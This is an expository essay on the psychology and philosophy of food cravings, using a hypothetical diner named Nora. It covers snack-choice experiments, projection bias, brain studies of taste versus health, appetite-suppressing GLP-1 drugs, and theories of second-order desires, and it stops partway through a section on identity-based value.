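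In a common test of unconscious craving, people see pairs of food pictures and researchers record how quickly they pick one. The psychologist Remco Havermans argued in 2011 that it is very hard to separate craving from enjoyment with such tests. Someone may pick the chocolate quickly just because she expects it to taste good. Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Nuts, Energy Balance and Body Weight*, people are good at reporting how much they like a food but often misjudge how much they unconsciously crave it. Nora's craving for an everyday slice of cake may plausibly be out of proportion to the pleasure she gets from it, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence from rats.

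### Choosing a snack a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested whether people allow for changes in their hunger when they choose food in advance. They offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam, who did not know they were in an experiment. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and borrelnoten (crunchy coated nuts). Each person chose a snack to receive the following week. Half chose just after lunch, when most people are full, and half in the late afternoon, when most are hungry. The snack was due at one of the same two times of day, which made four groups of 50. When the researchers brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again and pretended not to know the earlier choices.

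| State when choosing ahead | State when eating | Unhealthy snack, chosen ahead | Unhealthy snack, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The last column follows from the numbers of people who changed their minds. (The original table implies 44% rather than 42% for the third group, but 42% fits the other results.)

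People correctly expected to want different snacks when hungry than when full. But their choices also depended on how hungry they were when choosing, which was irrelevant to a snack they would eat a week later. Being hungry when choosing raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 percentage points for snacks to be eaten in the late afternoon and by 16 points for snacks to be eaten after lunch.

Employees also shifted strongly towards unhealthy snacks on the day itself. About half chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but 83% did so when it was time to eat. Of the 99 who had first chosen fruit, 70 switched, compared with 5 of the 101 who had first chosen something unhealthy. This shift was much larger than the one Sadoff and colleagues found on grocery customers' doorsteps.

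Misjudging future hunger can't explain this shift in the first and last groups, because their hunger was the same both times. Among people who were full both times, the share choosing an unhealthy snack still rose from 26% to 70%. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. They compare these employees to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, knowing full well how much they like smoking.

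When choosing in advance, women picked slightly fewer unhealthy snacks than men, though not significantly so, but on the day they picked significantly more. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this from an earlier survey, in which more women than men regarded sweet foods as pleasant but unhealthy. If that is the reason, the people who felt Nora's conflict most strongly also changed their minds the most.

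The study inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it. People are also more tired in the late afternoon, and some may think of a chocolate bar as an afternoon snack. Read and van Leeuwen also suggest that planning to eat healthily helps a little, because the groups that had chosen more fruit in advance took more on the day. But the differences were small. Among people who were hungry when the snack arrived, 46 of the 50 who had also been hungry when they planned took an unhealthy one, compared with 44 of the 50 who had been full.

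### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, use these results to support a more general claim. People foresee the direction in which their tastes will change, but underestimate how much they will change. In the simplest version of their model:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

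A state is anything that affects a person's tastes, such as hunger. The number a ranges from 0, where the person correctly predicts how she will feel, to 1, where she assumes she will feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose cake is worth 8 to Nora when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and that a is 0.5. If she is hungry and ordering for a time when she will be full, she predicts that the cake will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. If fruit is always worth 4 to her, she will order the cake and then wish she had ordered fruit. She would avoid this mistake if a were below 1/3, because the predicted value of the cake, 2 + 6a, would then be less than 4.

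She can also make the opposite mistake. If she is full and ordering for a time when she will be hungry, she again predicts that the cake will be worth 5, though it will be worth 8. Offered a sandwich that is worth 6 whether she is hungry or full, she will order the sandwich and later wish she had ordered the cake.

Loewenstein and colleagues find the same pattern outside food. In one experiment, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. When rewarded for guessing the other group's price accurately, the owners guessed $3.93 and the others guessed $4.39. Both groups correctly guessed that owners would set the higher price, but they underestimated the difference.

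The snack study gives a rough idea of how large a might be. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of people who were in the same state both times as their true preferences, which gives 78% unhealthy snacks for hungry people and 26% for full people. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full picked 42%. That is 16 points too high, out of a gap of 52, so a would be about 0.3. By the same calculation, a would be about 0.4 for full people choosing for a hungry time. (Shares of people aren't utilities, so these numbers are only indicative.)

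But those may not have been the employees' true preferences. When the snacks arrived, 76% of the people who were full took an unhealthy one. If those choices reflected their true preferences, the hungry people who had chosen in advance for a time when they would be full picked too few unhealthy snacks, whereas projection bias predicts too many. So projection bias can explain why people's hunger affected their plans, but not why so many abandoned those plans when the snack arrived.

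Projection bias could also explain why Nora orders cake for tomorrow's lunch when she is hungry and fruit when she has just eaten. This looked like a change in how much she cares about her figure. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, the value she gets from cake depends on her hunger in a fixed way, and her orders are inconsistent only because she predicts the effects of hunger badly. They contrast this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person's preferences are themselves inconsistent and the person can be fully aware of it.

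In principle, we could tell these apart by helping Nora predict more accurately how she will feel at lunch. If she then changes her order, her original choice was a mistake. If she still wants the cake, she probably cares less about her figure when she is hungry, even for a meal she will eat when full.

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their simple formula is too restrictive to be a general definition. It uses the same value of a for every state, so a person would have to be as bad at predicting thirst as at predicting a cocaine addiction. It also doesn't allow hungry people to predict worse than full people. They also assume in their model that people don't notice their own bias, but someone who makes a point of never shopping on an empty stomach has evidently noticed it.

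### Weighing taste against health

The café formula adds a score for taste to a weighted score for figure. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, looked for something similar in the brain. They scanned 37 people who said they were dieting. Each person rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. The researchers then picked a food the person had rated neutral on both, and asked her to choose between it and each of the others. She knew she would actually get one of her choices. Nineteen of the dieters rejected most foods they found tasty but unhealthy, while the other eighteen chose by taste alone.

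In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low behind the forehead, rose with how strongly a person preferred the food on offer. In the nineteen who showed self-control, it rose with their ratings of both taste and health, while in the other eighteen it rose only with their taste ratings. A second region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), was more active when people resisted a tasty, unhealthy food than when they gave in. Hare and colleagues concluded that the brain computes a single value for each food, and that the DLPFC makes that value reflect health as well as taste.

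Part of this result was predictable because the researchers had grouped people by their choices. If activity in the vmPFC follows what people prefer, it will also follow health in people who were picked because health affected their preferences. The role of the DLPFC is more informative but less certain, because the first analysis found no direct connection between the two regions and the researchers then traced a path through a third.

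Correlations like these also can't show that the DLPFC causes self-control. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues tested whether it does by using magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the left DLPFC. People became more likely to choose a small sum of money now over a larger one later, but they rated the sums just as attractive as before. This supports a causal role in self-control. It fits less well with the idea that the region works by changing how valuable the options seem, although the experiment involved money, not food.

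A later study from the same Caltech laboratory further complicated the idea of a single value. Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice* reports that the brains of its participants showed a struggle that the dieters' brains had not. The researchers speculate that dieters are more used to controlling themselves. If so, the single value that Hare and colleagues found may be partly a result of practice.

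Taste may also influence choices sooner than health does. In 2015 Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues asked people to choose between foods by moving a computer mouse, and recorded the cursor's path. Taste began to affect the path about 195 milliseconds before health did, and differences in this timing explained between 13% and 39% of the differences in people's self-control. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* later found a similar gap of 144 milliseconds. If health affects choices later, someone who chooses in a hurry may in effect give it less weight.

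However, the measured delay could partly be an illusion. Health usually affects these choices less than taste does, and a weaker influence takes longer to show up in the path of a cursor, even if both influences start together. In 2020, Silvia Maier and colleagues addressed this with a model that separately estimates when each attribute enters a decision and how much it counts. Across four experiments, they found that timing and weight could change independently.

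Lopez, Stillman and colleagues (2018), in *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)*, recommend mouse-tracking for studying self-control because it can show competing processes as they unfold. A person who is torn between two foods tends to curve the cursor towards the one she rejects before reaching the one she chooses. Georgii, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *The dynamics of self-control*, used the method with 62 women who differed in how much they restrained their eating to control their weight. The women chose one food from each of the 153 possible pairs of 18 foods.

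Liking influenced the women's choices far more than anything else did. When one food's advantage in liking grew by one standard deviation, the odds of choosing it rose more than ninefold. When two foods were equally well liked, the women tended to choose the one they thought had more calories. This tendency was weaker in the more restrained eaters, but it was still present in women one standard deviation above the average in restraint. The more restrained eaters did not move the cursor in noticeably wider curves overall, so a person can take her figure into account without any visible struggle.

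Hunger shifts the balance further towards taste. March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, tested 70 people twice, once hungry and once after a protein shake. They chose between pairs of foods while a camera tracked their eyes. Each food appeared as a photograph with a Nutri-Score, a colour-coded health grade. People preferred the tastier food in both sessions, but the odds that they chose it were about a fifth lower after the shake. This effect was only just statistically significant, but it was considerably stronger when the researchers compared foods by how much people wanted them, or by their calories, instead of by taste.

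When hungry, people also spent more of their time looking at the photographs and less at the labels. March and Gluth estimate that the direct effect of hunger on choice falls from 0.27 to 0.19 once they take attention into account, so attention accounts for less than a third of the effect. According to their model, hunger both increases the weight of taste and makes people discount health more when they are not looking at the label. If so, w depends partly on where Nora is looking. But hungry people may just like looking at pictures of food, and in a café there is usually no health label next to the cake.

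Hunger seems mainly to change the value of food, rather than making people more impatient in general, as a change in discounting would. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) gave 70 people three kinds of choice, both when they were hungry and when they were full. The participants chose between foods, between a smaller book voucher sooner and a larger one later, and between money for themselves and money for a charity. When hungry, they chose tastier foods but were no more impatient or selfish. Some earlier studies did find that hunger affects choices that don't involve food, so the question isn't settled.

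### Drugs that reduce appetite

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and the older drug liraglutide both imitate it. Tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. Doctors prescribe these drugs for diabetes and obesity. They are also useful evidence about Nora's conflict, because they weaken appetite without obviously changing a person's reasons for wanting to be thin.

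In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 114 adults to six weeks of tirzepatide, liraglutide or a placebo. Several of the researchers work for Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide. By the third week, people on tirzepatide were eating much less at a test lunch than people on the placebo. They had fewer cravings for sweet, fatty and starchy foods, but their cravings for fruit and vegetables had not changed. On a questionnaire about how strongly people respond to food around them, the tirzepatide group's average score fell by 1.0 from 3.2, while the placebo group's score stayed the same.

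Any effect of tirzepatide on restraint, meaning deliberate efforts to eat less, appears small compared with its effect on craving. Martin and colleagues report no effect on restraint, which would fit the idea that the drug acts on only one side of the conflict, but the evidence for this is thin. Restraint rose by 1.3 points more with tirzepatide than with the placebo, which just missed statistical significance, and by 1.4 points more with liraglutide, which was just significant.

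It is harder to say whether people enjoy food less on these drugs. The tirzepatide trial did not test how good food tasted. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier 12-week trial in which semaglutide reduced both liking and implicit wanting for fatty savoury foods, but not for fatty sweet ones. If that is right, the drug doesn't separate craving from enjoyment as clearly as the dopamine experiments did. But people in such trials usually rate pictures of food, so a lower rating may only mean they expect to enjoy the food less. As with projection bias, someone who isn't hungry may underestimate how good the food would taste.

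Patients often say the drugs silence "food noise", the persistent thoughts about food that some people find intrusive. In *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, a 2025 interview study, many described this as a relief, and some said they might forget to eat. One patient said, "I'm not looking forward to a meal because I'm not thinking about it." That could also be a loss for someone who used to enjoy looking forward to dinner.

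Measurements of these changes are still fairly weak. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, a pilot study, followed 38 patients for their first three months on either drug. Their cravings for sweet and savoury foods fell by roughly 1.5 to 2.7 points on a ten-point scale, but the change varied a great deal between patients, and the study had no untreated comparison group. Ortiz-Martínez (2026), in *Food Noise in Obesity*, found two questionnaires designed to measure food noise, but not enough evidence that either can detect the effects of treatment.

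Some effects on the brain may also fade during treatment. In the tirzepatide trial, pictures of fatty, sugary foods produced less activity in several brain regions with the drug than with the placebo after three weeks, but not after six. Martin and colleagues suggest that people may have got used to the pictures, and warn that they made many comparisons without correcting for this. *Examining the Omission of Dietary Quality Data* describes a similar result from a study of 20 people with diabetes. Their brains responded less to food pictures with liraglutide than with insulin after ten days, but the difference had gone after twelve weeks.

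John Wilding and colleagues reported in 2022 that participants in a large semaglutide trial regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping the drug. This suggests that their appetite came back, but it is only indirect evidence about craving. People's bodies also use less energy after they lose weight, so they can regain it without craving food more than they did before treatment.

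Suppose Nora takes one of these drugs and starts choosing the fruit. The drug may have revealed what she preferred all along by removing a craving that got in the way. This interpretation is most convincing if she still enjoys cake as much as ever, since only the craving would then have weakened. But the semaglutide trial suggests that enjoyment may fall too, at least for some foods. In that case, the cake is worth less to her than it was, and her new choice is weak evidence of what she preferred before.

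Even if Nora's enjoyment of cake stays the same, losing interest in it on the drug doesn't reveal her true preference, any more than losing interest after a large lunch does. In Loewenstein and colleagues' terms, the drug puts her in a different state, rather like being full for months at a time. Her choices in that state show what she prefers in it, but not that it should count for more than hunger. Nor would the return of her appetite when she stops taking the drug show that hunger should count for more. It is therefore safer to say that the drug changes her preference between the cake and the fruit. If she takes it because she wants to crave cake less, that wish is a reason to give her choices on the drug more weight, but it doesn't show that the drug has revealed anything.

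## Wanting to want something else

Nora's wish to crave cake less is what philosophers call a second-order want, a want about another of her wants. They call a want about the world or one's own body a first-order want. People often confuse this distinction with the one between short-term and long-term wants. Nora's want to be thin is long-term, but it is first-order because it is about her body, and she could have it without minding her cravings.

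| | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Nora wants the cake in front of her. | Nora wants her craving to go away until she has left the café. |
| Long-term | Nora wants to be thin. | Nora wants to become someone who doesn't crave cake. Omar, who also wants to be thin, wants to go on craving it. |

Omar has the same two first-order wants as Nora. He often orders the fruit, but he enjoys looking forward to cake and would turn down a drug that took this away, whereas Nora would take it.

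Nora may have several reasons for wanting to crave cake less. She may find it unpleasant to resist, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, or expect to eat less cake if she craved it less. Both reasons would disappear if cake stopped being fattening. But she may also dislike being preoccupied with dessert, and that reason would remain. Paying the café on Monday to bring her fruit on Saturday would be weak evidence of a second-order want to crave cake less, since she might only want to be thin and expect to give in.

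### Frankfurt's addicts, restated for eating

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made second-order wants a standard topic with *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He argued that persons differ from other animals in the structure of their will, and that the ability to reason is not the essential difference. Notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College collect his definitions:

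- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat the cake.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he doesn't want to take it. Similarly, a dietitian who has never cared for sweets might want to know what it is like to crave cake, without wanting the craving to make her eat any. She has a second-order desire to crave cake, but no second-order volition to be moved by the craving.

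Omar is in a similar position on the evenings when he wants to order fruit. He is glad to crave the cake, but he wants to act on his wish to be thin. Nora also wants to resist her craving, but she would rather not have it. If she eats the fruit after a struggle, she has resisted the craving, which would satisfy Omar, but she still had a craving she didn't want.

Frankfurt thought that someone is a person because they have second-order volitions, meaning that they want a particular desire to determine what they do. He used three addicts to explain why. One of them, the unwilling addict, wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the stronger one, but he takes the drug anyway. Similarly, someone might finish a cake while wishing that her desire to be thin had been stronger. According to Frankfurt, such a person can meaningfully say that the force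 that moved her was not her own.

The wanton may have the same two first-order desires, conflicting just as sharply, but he has no preference about which one moves him to act. A wanton eater can compare cafés, save up for the best cake and feel torn between eating it and staying thin, but he never considers whether he wants to be the kind of eater he is. Frankfurt counted all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons.

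The willing addict is as addicted as the other two, but he is delighted about it. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. The equivalent for food is someone who couldn't give up chocolate and would be dismayed to stop wanting it.

These examples also support Frankfurt's account of freedom. For him, a person has free will if she is free to have the will she wants. Neither the unwilling addict nor the willing one has free will, because his craving would move him to take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt says that the willing addict still takes the drug freely, because he wants to be moved by that craving, and that this is enough to hold him responsible for taking it.

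Addiction makes the distinctions clear because the addict always gives in to the craving, whereas people often resist ordinary cravings. When Nora eats the cake, she may have tried to resist her craving and failed, or she may have decided that she didn't mind acting on it this evening. She resembles the unwilling addict only in the first case.

### Preferences about preferences

Frankfurt wrote about desires one at a time. The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey put the idea in terms of preferences in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). In Jeffrey's decision theory, people have preferences between propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "Nora eats cake" is a proposition, and so is "Nora prefers cake to fruit", so she can have preferences about both.

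Let C stand for "Nora eats cake" and F for "Nora eats fruit". Jeffrey's pattern is then:

1. Nora prefers C to F.
2. Nora prefers "Nora prefers F to C" to "Nora prefers C to F".

In line 1 Nora ranks two desserts, and in line 2 she ranks two states of her own mind. The lines don't contradict each other, because a contradiction would require her to rank the same two things in opposite orders. We also can't work out line 2 from line 1. Omar also prefers cake to fruit tonight, but unlike Nora, he prefers having that preference. So we can't work out which preferences a person would prefer to have, even from a complete list of how she ranks desserts.

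According to one argument, however, nobody rational could be in Nora's position. Suppose eating cake is worth 6 to her and eating fruit is worth 5. If she preferred fruit, she would eat fruit, which is worse by her present ranking. So she should be glad that she prefers cake. By the same reasoning, everyone should want to keep their present preferences.

The argument works if Nora cares only about which dessert she eats tonight. But suppose she also cares about what she prefers while she eats it, and values the four combinations like this:

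| | While preferring cake | While preferring fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Eats cake | 6 | 3 |
| Eats fruit | 5 | 8 |

The left-hand column describes her as she is now, where cake is worth 6 and fruit is worth 5. If she came to prefer fruit, she would eat fruit, which would be worth 8. She would therefore rather be someone who prefers fruit, but until she is, she will choose cake. All four combinations fit in one ranking, so her preferences are consistent. The table also passes Broome's test, because it is reasonable to count eating fruit contentedly and eating it while longing for cake as different outcomes.

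Nora might prefer cake at any single dinner and still prefer a year of fruit to a year of cake. She could then want to prefer fruit simply because that preference would last beyond one dinner and lead to the better year. This second-order want follows from her ranking of meals, as long as the ranking covers whole years. But if she would still want to be rid of her craving for cake when it made no difference to what she ate, that want would not be part of any ranking of meals, however long the period.

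In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised economists for expecting a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do and describe what he actually chooses. Someone with no use for distinctions between these things could be perfectly consistent, Sen wrote, but "must be a bit of a fool". The passage is quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), a philosophy blog post.

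Nora's scores from the café show how quickly the orderings multiply. Adding the sundae gives three desserts:

- By taste alone, she ranks sundae, cake, fruit.
- With a weight of 1 on her figure, she ranks cake, fruit, sundae.
- With a weight of 2, she ranks fruit, cake, sundae.

The ranking by taste shows what she would enjoy most, and the ranking with a weight of 1 describes what she orders at eight. If she thinks at noon that she ought to have the fruit, the ranking with a weight of 2 may be closer to what she believes she should do.

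Sen proposed that people also rank such orderings, and he called the result a meta-ranking. Nora might put the ordering of fruit first, cake second and sundae third at the top, the ordering she chooses by at eight somewhere below it, and the ordering by taste alone at the bottom. Her meta-ranking here reflects how much she thinks her figure should matter. Sen was mainly interested in morality, where a person may act on one ordering and think another morally better, but the same structure applies equally well to choices about food.

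A meta-ranking doesn't reduce to a ranking of meals either. Without ties, three desserts can be ordered in 6 ways, and those 6 orderings can themselves be ordered in 720 ways. Knowing which of the 6 orderings Nora uses to choose doesn't narrow down which of the 720 is her meta-ranking. Her own ordering could come first or last in it without contradiction, because the meta-ranking compares orderings and never compares cake with fruit directly.

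### Does the higher level speak for the person?

The philosopher Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order want is just another want, so adding one to a conflict doesn't give any of the wants special status. If he is right, we can't conclude that Nora *really* wants the fruit just because she endorses that want and disowns the other.

Suppose Nora craves cake, wants to be thin and wants not to crave cake. If the last want represents what she really wants because it is about another want, then a want about that want should represent her even better. She might think she worries too much about food and wish she didn't mind her cravings. Acting on this third-order want would mean leaving the craving alone, but she could also have a fourth-order want not to have the third. The lecturer at Pomona College asks students why we should stop at the second order.

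Hardly anyone has fourth-order wants about dessert, but that doesn't answer Watson's objection. Nora may have stopped at a lower order because she got bored, and a person can be as indifferent to her second-order wants as the wanton is to his first-order ones.

Watson's alternative was to distinguish what a person values from what she merely wants. When Nora deliberates, she usually asks whether the cake is worth having, not which of her desires should move her. If she judges that it isn't and eats it anyway, she has acted against her values, and we can explain this without mentioning second-order wants. But she might also judge that fruit would be the better choice, order the cake and be entirely happy about it. Watson accepted in 1987 that people sometimes wholly embrace what they do not judge best, so a person's value judgments don't always represent her own standpoint either.

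Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971, saying that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he explained why this needn't be arbitrary by comparing it to checking arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the result forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In the same way, Nora can stop reflecting on her craving once she is confident that more reflection wouldn't change her mind.

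She must also be wholehearted, meaning her higher-order wants don't conflict. If she wants to stop craving cake but also wants to remain someone who loves food, she isn't wholehearted, and there may be no fact about which of her first-order wants is really hers. Later, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt explained wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's higher-order want, which requires only having no interest in changing it. That does end the regress, because having no interest in a change is not a further want.

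The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because a sum has a correct answer that repeated checking can help find. It isn't clear what fact Nora's confidence would reflect, and she could be confident because she is stubborn. Satisfaction has a similar problem. As the philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out, a person can lack any interest in changing because she is depressed or exhausted. Someone worn down by years of worrying about her weight may have stopped questioning how she feels about food, but this hardly shows that the worry reflects what she really wants.

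Bratman's own answer, which he developed from the mid-1990s, relies on policies. A policy is a standing intention, such as always wearing a seat belt. The relevant policies concern which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. Nora might have a policy of giving her cravings no weight on weekdays. She would still feel them, but wouldn't count them in favour of ordering cake.

Policies have a claim to represent where Nora stands because they guide her shopping and arrangements, and connect what she intends on Monday with what she does on Saturday. Bratman, following a tradition going back to John Locke, holds that such connections are part of what makes someone the same person over time. Watson's objection has less force here because a policy gets its authority from how it organises her life, without needing a still higher want. Bratman keeps a version of Frankfurt's satisfaction,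 since a policy represents where a person stands only if no other policy of hers challenges it.

Bratman's view seems to me the most convincing of these, though it has awkward results. If Nora sincerely wishes she didn't crave cake but has never adopted a policy about it, the wish has no special authority. And if she drops her weekday policy whenever there is cake, she probably doesn't have one. A policy can also come from a suspect source, such as a family that taught her to be ashamed of eating, and still organise her life.

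### Whose side people take

People don't consistently identify someone's "true self" with her higher-level desires. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, when someone rejects her own desire to do something bad, people tend to say that the desire is not part of her true self, but when she rejects a desire to do something good, they tend to say that it is. They seem to pick the good desire, whichever level it is on. If this extends to food, someone who approves of thinness will say that the real Nora wants fruit, and someone who approves of enjoying life will say that she wants cake. These are judgments about other people, and they could be mistaken.

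*Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey about conflicts in people's own lives between immediate enjoyment and long-term health. The title refers to a rhetorical question from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*: how many people resolve to eat more chocolate doughnuts next year? Thaler and Sunstein describe a person as having a far-sighted Planner and a short-sighted Doer, and Grubiak and colleagues used the survey to find out how far people identify with each.

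Judgments that favoured spontaneity were about as common, and as strong, as judgments that favoured self-control. Before answering, some participants recalled enjoying themselves and others recalled the satisfaction of achieving a health goal, but this made little difference to their judgments. Most participants agreed both that it is important to stick to long-term plans and that occasional small enjoyments do no harm. These answers are compatible if a good plan allows occasional small enjoyments. The sample was not representative, so the even split may not hold for the general population. Still, the split counts against assuming that anyone who eats cake despite a health goal wishes she hadn't.

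Grubiak and colleagues also review a diary study by Liam Delaney and Leonhard Lades, in which 142 people reported 2,059 desires from the previous day. About 69% of the desires conflicted with one of the person's goals, and people made no attempt to resist 44% of those. When they tried, they failed about a third of the time. A conflict between a desire and a goal can be entirely first-order, so the diaries don't measure second-order wants. But if people always sided with their goals, we would not expect them to give in without trying to resist. Some of them may have been willing, and others may have been wantons or tired of resisting.

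### Wishing one liked different food

A few psychologists have measured second-order wants more directly. DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, asked 112 students at Ohio State University about McDonald's. Each student rated, from 1 (strongly opposed) to 9 (strongly support), the attitude they actually had, the one they would ideally like to have and the one they felt they ought to have. The actual and ideal ratings differed for 69 students, of whom 46 wanted a less positive attitude and 23 a more positive one.

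The students then rated how likely they were to eat at McDonald's in the next month, also on a nine-point scale. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point of actual attitude was associated with a likelihood rating about half a point higher, and each extra point of ideal attitude with one about 0.4 points higher. So a student who wished she liked McDonald's less rated herself less likely to eat there than one who liked it equally well and was happy with that.

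By contrast, students who felt they *ought* to like McDonald's less said they were slightly more likely to eat there, other things being equal. DeMarree and colleagues suggest that they may have been rebelling against others' expectations. This result disappeared when the ideal ratings were left out of the analysis, so it may mean little. But it matters for interpreting the main finding, because a combined rating of "ideal" and "ought" did not significantly predict the students' intentions, and Nora's wish not to crave cake could easily be a mixture of the two.

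These ratings may also reveal little about appetite. A student might want to oppose McDonald's because of how it treats its workers, but still love the fries. People also don't always eat what they say they intend to, as the customers who swapped their groceries at the door showed.

In another experiment, which involved real consumption, DeMarree and colleagues gave 168 students at the University at Buffalo a cup of coffee to evaluate. The students first chose how much sugar, sweetener and creamer to add, then rated how they felt about drinking coffee and how they would like to feel. The two ratings differed in 79% of cases, usually because the student wanted to like coffee more. Many of these differences must have been slight, since each rating was an average of three questions and any gap counted.

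Students who liked coffee asked for fewer additions, while those who wanted to like it asked for more. This is the best evidence in the paper that the two ratings measure different things. If both were imperfect measures of how much a person likes coffee, they should have predicted changes in the same direction. But the result is fragile, because the analysis left out the 13 students who had asked for more than five additions, and including them made it narrowly miss statistical significance.

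The wish to like coffee had no significant overall effect on how much the students drank. Among those most committed to liking coffee more, a stronger wish seemed to go with drinking more, but not significantly. The students' actual liking for coffee did not significantly predict how much they drank in this analysis either, so the measure may have been too crude. The time they spent on the questionnaires was a much stronger predictor of how much they drank.

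The paper's other two experiments concerned how people seek out and judge information. Across all four, the average correlation between desired attitudes and the outcomes was about 0.19 after controlling for actual attitudes, which corresponds to less than 4% of the differences between people. None of the experiments changed people's second-order wants to test their effect, so even this modest link may not be causal.

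*Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies* (Wheeler and DeMarree, 2019) reports that, on a typical topic in its studies, nearly half of participants wanted a different attitude from the one they had. The figure ranged from 16% for nudity to 77% for students' attitudes to exams. The instructions to participants mentioned that actual and desired attitudes are sometimes the same, to avoid suggesting that everyone ought to want a different one.

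Results may depend on how researchers ask. Rather than collect separate ratings, they can ask people directly whether they would like to feel differently and by how much, which is closer to asking about a second-order want. In one of the 2017 experiments, the separate ratings predicted which articles people wanted to read, but answers to the direct question did not. Wheeler and DeMarree later wrote that the direct question may be the better predictor, based on preliminary evidence.

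People occasionally succeed in changing how they feel, but the gap between the feelings they have and the ones they want often persists, according to *Motivated Attitude Change*, a short University at Buffalo summary of this research. Wheeler and DeMarree think this is partly because of the thing itself, since someone who loves the taste of cake can't easily talk herself out of liking it. DeMarree and colleagues add that facts tend to be less effective than feelings at changing an attitude based on feeling. Learning that cake is unhealthy may therefore leave a person's enjoyment untouched and only make her wish she enjoyed it less.

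## Being thin as part of who one is

Thinness may be part of how a person sees herself, which can make wanting to be thin as hard to give up as loving cake. Wanting to be thin is then an identity goal, a goal of being a certain kind of person rather than getting a certain thing. Armstrong handles such preferences separately from others when he combines a person's preferences into one utility function.

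### Three reasons to want to be thin

Suppose Nora wants to be thin for her health. One slice of cake barely affects her health, which depends more on how she eats and lives over years. Health also limits how thin she should want to be, since being too thin is dangerous. At some point, her health becomes a reason to eat the cake.

If she cares about how others respond, her reason to refuse the cake depends on who they are and what they admire. She would lose this reason if she moved to a place where nobody cared about weight. Caring about others' responses can even give her a reason to eat the cake, when refusing a slice would hurt a friend.

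If she wants to be the kind of person who is disciplined and slim, a single slice of cake can matter a lot, even if nobody sees her eat it and it never shows on her body. If she wants to be thin for health or admiration, a drug that reduced her appetite would give her what she wants. But it might not if she wants to be someone who resists cake, because she would have little desire for it left to resist.

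In the café, cake scored 4 points more than fruit for taste. For each reason, the table shows how much Nora might lose by choosing the cake, in the same arbitrary units.

| Situation | Health | Others' responses | Identity | Total cost | Nora prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, alone | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | cake |
| Friend's birthday | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | cake |
| Evening after a resolution | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5.5 | fruit |

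The slice affects her figure the same way each time, so caring about her figure by a fixed amount can't explain these choices. The choices are still consistent if eating the slice and breaking a resolution counts as a different outcome from just eating it, which seems fair by Broome's standard.

People may be wrong about why they want to be thin. *The role of motivational components in metamotivational monitoring in medical students* uses a distinction from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, between valuing something as part of oneself and doing it for outside reasons, which include rewards, punishments and avoiding shame. Nora might therefore say that being thin is part of who she is when she mostly wants to avoid shame.

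### Identity as a source of value

Berkman, Livingston and Kahn (2017), in *Finding The "Self" in Self-Regulation*, propose that people value an option more when it fits their identity. By identity they mean a fairly stable picture of oneself, including one's core values, social groups and long-term goals. In their identity-value model, this adds a term to the café formula:

utility = taste + w × figure + m × identity

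With w at 1, cake scores 6 and fruit 5. Suppose fruit scores 1 for identity and cake 0. If Nora is thinking of herself as a healthy eater and m is 2, fruit scores 7 and she chooses it. If that identity isn't on her mind, m is 0 and she chooses the cake.

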